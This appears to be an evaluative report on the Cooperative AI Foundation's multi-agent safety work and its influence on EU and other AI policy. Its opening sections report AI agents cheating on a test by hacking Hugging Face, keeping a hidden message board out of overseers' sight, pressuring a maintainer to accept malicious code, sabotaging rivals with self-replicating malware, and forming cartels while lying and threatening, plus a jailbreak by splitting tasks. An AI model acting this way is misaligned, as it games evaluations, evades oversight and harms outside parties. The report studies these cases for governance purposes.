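The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. That August, CAIF's research strategist, Will Anderson, argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that recent events had confirmed the 2025 report's warnings. His job gives him an interest in that conclusion, but he drew on disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

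In the most striking case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they set up a hidden message board, using file names in a software store they had compromised, and shared ways to break into systems. In its written reasoning, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

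In the second case, the AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The model tried to pressure a volunteer who maintained open-source software into accepting malicious code. Copies of it also used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs that were meant to be separate. The third case came to light in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out.

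Journalists have since reported similar behaviour. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteer researchers then found more such sites.

The OpenAI and Mythos cases are good evidence of collusion. Agents that should have worked alone cooperated against other people's interests on real systems. Still, these were tests, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident shows that agents can collude, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The GTG-1002 case does little to answer the reservation, which concerned unintended failures, because humans planned that attack and the agents followed their instructions.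 It does show that criminals can get around safeguards by splitting up a task, as the funders of the joint call feared.

It is less clear that the group made its members worse. Anderson acknowledges that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have brought misbehaving agents together more than it corrupted well-behaved ones. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents using the same amount of computation, but argues that coordination probably matters more in a real attack, where speed is important and one agent can tell another what to look for.

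There is less evidence about the other two failure modes, miscoordination and conflict between agents. None of the three incidents was a case of either. Conflict did occur in another Anthropic experiment, in which agents had instructions to convert a shared codebase into different programming languages. They often sabotaged one another, and some used self-replicating malware.

The nearest parallel to the petrol stations is Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. In it, Claude formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals. Anthropic blamed some of Claude's business training and its training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without these. The case supports CAIF's argument for testing agents together, since a test of one agent alone would have missed the cartels. It also supports critics who say better training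 of individual agents can prevent many group failures.

Anderson writes that "none of this was unanticipated", and quotes the 2025 report's warning that groups of agents may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has. That warning is broad, and the report's three failure modes and seven risk factors could cover almost any incident involving several agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* was more specific, warning of rogue swarms and of attacks divided into harmless-looking parts. CAIF identified the right area of risk, but its report did not predict these events in any detail.

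The reservation about collusion is now out of date for copies of the same model, which have colluded repeatedly. It still largely holds for agents that belong to different companies or people, which are CAIF's main concern. The agents in each of the OpenAI and Mythos incidents came from a single developer, and the cartels existed only in a simulation.

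## Has its direct work with policymakers changed any rule or standard?

There is no public evidence that CAIF has changed a rule or standard. The best candidate is a few words in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The drafters added them at about the time CAIF was arguing for something similar, but did not say who had asked for the change. The words place only a light duty on companies.

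### What CAIF asked for in 2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, from September 2024, summarises discussions at a retreat in California that June, so its ideas came from the researchers who attended as much as from the charity. They wanted regulators who test AI in a sandbox, a controlled trial setting, to test several agents together. They also suggested giving agents identifiers, like number plates on cars, and using new tools to track what each agent does. They called for ways to establish who is liable when several agents are involved.

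In the case of the two petrol stations, an investigator could use an identifier to find out whose software set each price, and a record of behaviour to see how each agent had responded to past price cuts.

The participants thought regulators could not build all this alone, and expected private companies to provide much of the infrastructure. They also expected competition to weaken human oversight, because a company whose agents act without waiting for approval can move faster than its rivals.

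### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Its chairs assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

CAIF took part in the consultation in 2024 and, according to Tilli, argued for including multi-agent risks. A search for its submission found no public copy, so its exact requests are unknown. The drafts do show what changed:

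| Item in the Code | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion with other AI systems, as a source of risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miscoordination or conflict with other AI systems, as a source of risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interactions with other AI systems, as a source of risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any of these as a risk that every provider must assess | No | No | No |

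The first draft of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed "colluding" with other AI systems among the dangerous tendencies of models. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems", so the Code then included all three failure modes that CAIF later published in its own report that February.

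The match is suggestive, and the timing fits CAIF's account. Comments on the first draft closed in late November 2024, and the activities Tilli describes ran to the end of that year. But collusion was in the Code before anyone could comment on a draft, and miscoordination and conflict are obvious risks to list with it. The drafters' note on changes to this part of the Code does not mention the addition. CAIF was also one of many contributors, since nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

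The words could also have come from someone close to CAIF. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists Anka Reuel, who helped write the 2025 report with Hammond and colleagues, as a vice-chair. Her working group covered governance measures and another covered risk identification, but the chairs and vice-chairs of both groups jointly introduced that part of the first draft. If she suggested the addition, the credit would go more to CAIF's research network than to its consultation response.

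The published report seems to have had no further effect on this list. CAIF released it on 19 February 2025, three weeks before the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) opened the last round of comments. But the final wording on collusion, miscoordination and conflict is the same as in the second draft.

### How much the wording requires

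The Code separates risks from their sources. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must also look for other serious risks, and when they do, they should examine the model's tendencies, among other things. Collusion, miscoordination and conflict fall under this more open-ended search.

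The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, sets three conditions for one of these other risks to be "systemic". The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The petrol station case would probably fail the first condition, because pricing algorithms far simpler than today's models seem to have raised fuel margins in Germany. A provider could therefore follow the Code in full without testing for this kind of harm.

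The wording could matter more where collusion contributes to one of the four compulsory risks, as when OpenAI agents shared ways to break into Hugging Face. Providers must already assess the risk of cyberattacks, and the entry on collusion gives them a reason to consider whether ten copies of a model are more dangerous than one. But the Code's appendix on model evaluations requires only that tests match how testers expect people to use the model, and does not specifically require tests with several agents. Tests would include other agents only if the provider plans for such uses or knows of them.

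In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, CAIF staff members Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) welcomed the Code as the first governance framework to acknowledge multi-agent risks, but did not claim credit for this. They also wrote that the Code clarifies providers' obligations to mitigate these risks. This overstates the requirement, because a provider has to mitigate them only if it first finds that they contribute to an unacceptable systemic risk.

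CAIF may yet have a better opportunity to influence a standard. According to the same article, JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies, is to write standards that will replace the Code by 2027. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at CAIF's seminar in September 2026. If those standards required agents to be tested together, and the committee's papers showed that the requirement came from CAIF, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the present list.

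### Meetings in London and Paris

The Future Society, a nonprofit, organises the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI governance. The seventh took place in London in December 2025. CAIF held a reception for the speakers at the House of Lords the evening before, then joined two of the private discussions.

One discussion concerned "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that every country would treat as unacceptable. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), its staff argued that a group of agents could cross such a line even if no member did. Their example was agents creating a biological threat through harmless-looking steps. They wanted monitoring of whole groups as well as single agents.

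In the other discussion, on serious incidents, CAIF argued that harm could escalate through networks of agents, as it does in a market crash, or spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. It wanted those who report and contain incidents to coordinate their work and look for problems with no single point of failure.

The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* lists speakers from the European Commission's AI Office, the United Nations and the UK AI Security Institute, so these arguments reached people with influence. But outsiders can't tell whether CAIF persuaded them, because the discussions took place under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. The Future Society (2026) also anonymised the transcripts before analysing them.

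CAIF had more control over its next event, a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. CAIF says 40 experts in governance, policy, ethics, law and technical research took part. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' work on AI, had also spoken in London and later commented on drafts of the workshop's memo. The meetings have at least kept CAIF in touch with people who write standards and advise governments.

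### The 2026 memo

CAIF published the memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, in September 2026. In its summary, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists five areas for action but does not say who should take charge of each. Some bodies are better placed than others:

- Identify: give agents standard identifiers and set up registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible. Standards bodies would need to agree on a format, and companies would need to adopt it.
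- Evaluate: build tests and sandboxes that show how agents behave around other systems, including whether they fight, collude or manipulate each other. A government institute could test rival companies' agents together without revealing either company's secrets to the other.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain dangerous behaviour automatically, because people may react too slowly. Online marketplaces and payment networks could do this, since they deal with many companies' agents at once.
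- Report: record incidents early, before they grow into wider failures. Companies would send in the reports, and a regulator could compare them to find patterns that no company would notice alone.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour. This would involve legislators, courts and insurers, though a government could start by setting conditions for the agents it buys.

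Despite the title, the summary contains no numerical thresholds. Stock exchanges offer an example of a usable threshold, since they suspend trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. The memo draws lessons from financial markets, but a similar rule for agents would require several difficult choices.

Suppose a regulator wanted to stop two pricing agents from colluding. It would first need something to measure, such as the profit margin on a litre of petrol, and a competitive level to compare it with. It might then decide to replace both agents with fixed prices if the margin stayed 15% above that level for two weeks. If the limit were too low, an ordinary fall in wholesale prices could trigger it before pump prices caught up. If it were too high, drivers would go on overpaying. The regulator would also need the legal power to intervene.

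The memo's proposals are broader than the 2024 ones but not obviously more precise. The earlier post already included identifiers, joint tests, monitoring and liability. Incident reporting appeared in the August 2025 article, and automatic containment, insurance and purchasing standards are newer. In its invitation to the follow-up seminar, CAIF still treated the division of responsibilities as an open question. That may be reasonable for an early proposal, but an official would have to do most of the detailed work to turn the list into a regulation.

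### Agreement with other rules and guidance

Some rules and guidance already resemble parts of the memo. The ten principles in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include traceable identity, multi-agent stability, checks while agents are running, and the ability to interrupt them. These correspond closely to CAIF's first three actions. But *Singapore Consensus 2026* came out before the memo, and although it cites CAIF's research, this does not show that CAIF's policy proposals reached its writers.

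Incident reporting is the only one of the five with a clear counterpart in binding law. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. CAIF cannot be responsible for that requirement, because the Act became law in August 2024, a month before CAIF published its first set of proposals.

CAIF has since tried to influence how the EU applies a related duty under Article 73 of the Act, which covers serious incidents in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticised the Commission's guidelines on Article 73, which were due to take effect that August. This criticism would be evidence of influence only if the Commission had changed the guidelines in response, and there is no known official reply.

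CAIF had another chance to influence policy in the United States, where NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited outside advice on developing and deploying agents securely. Public replies include the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) and one from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. A search found no reply from CAIF, though one could exist in the official file. NIST nevertheless plans to keep treating multi-agent threats as a separate subject in its forthcoming security reports, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

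CAIF may not have influenced the Australian government's report on multi-agent systems either, although the two agree. In the report, Reid and colleagues thank five people for detailed feedback and ten for advice on industry practice, and none of them is on CAIF's staff.

CAIF does help other people who write about policy. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren thanks Marta Bieńkiewicz, CAIF's policy and partnerships manager, for feedback. Nugteren wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft. Such advice can spread ideas without leaving much of a record, so the public evidence may understate CAIF's influence, though feedback on a brief is still several steps away from a change in the law.

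### Limits on its policy role

CAIF is mainly a research funder, and its policy work seems to depend heavily on Bieńkiewicz. She wrote the 2024 post and the announcement of the 2026 memo, and co-wrote both articles on European rules with Natàlia Fernández Ashman, the communications officer. A team this small cannot follow every consultation in Brussels, Washington and London, which may be why CAIF has concentrated on Europe.

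CAIF cannot use the $10 million joint call to pay for advocacy, because the call bans funded projects from lobbying. A grantee could, for example, develop a reliable test for collusion between pricing agents, but could not use the grant to campaign for a law requiring it. The ban does not stop CAIF itself from speaking to officials.
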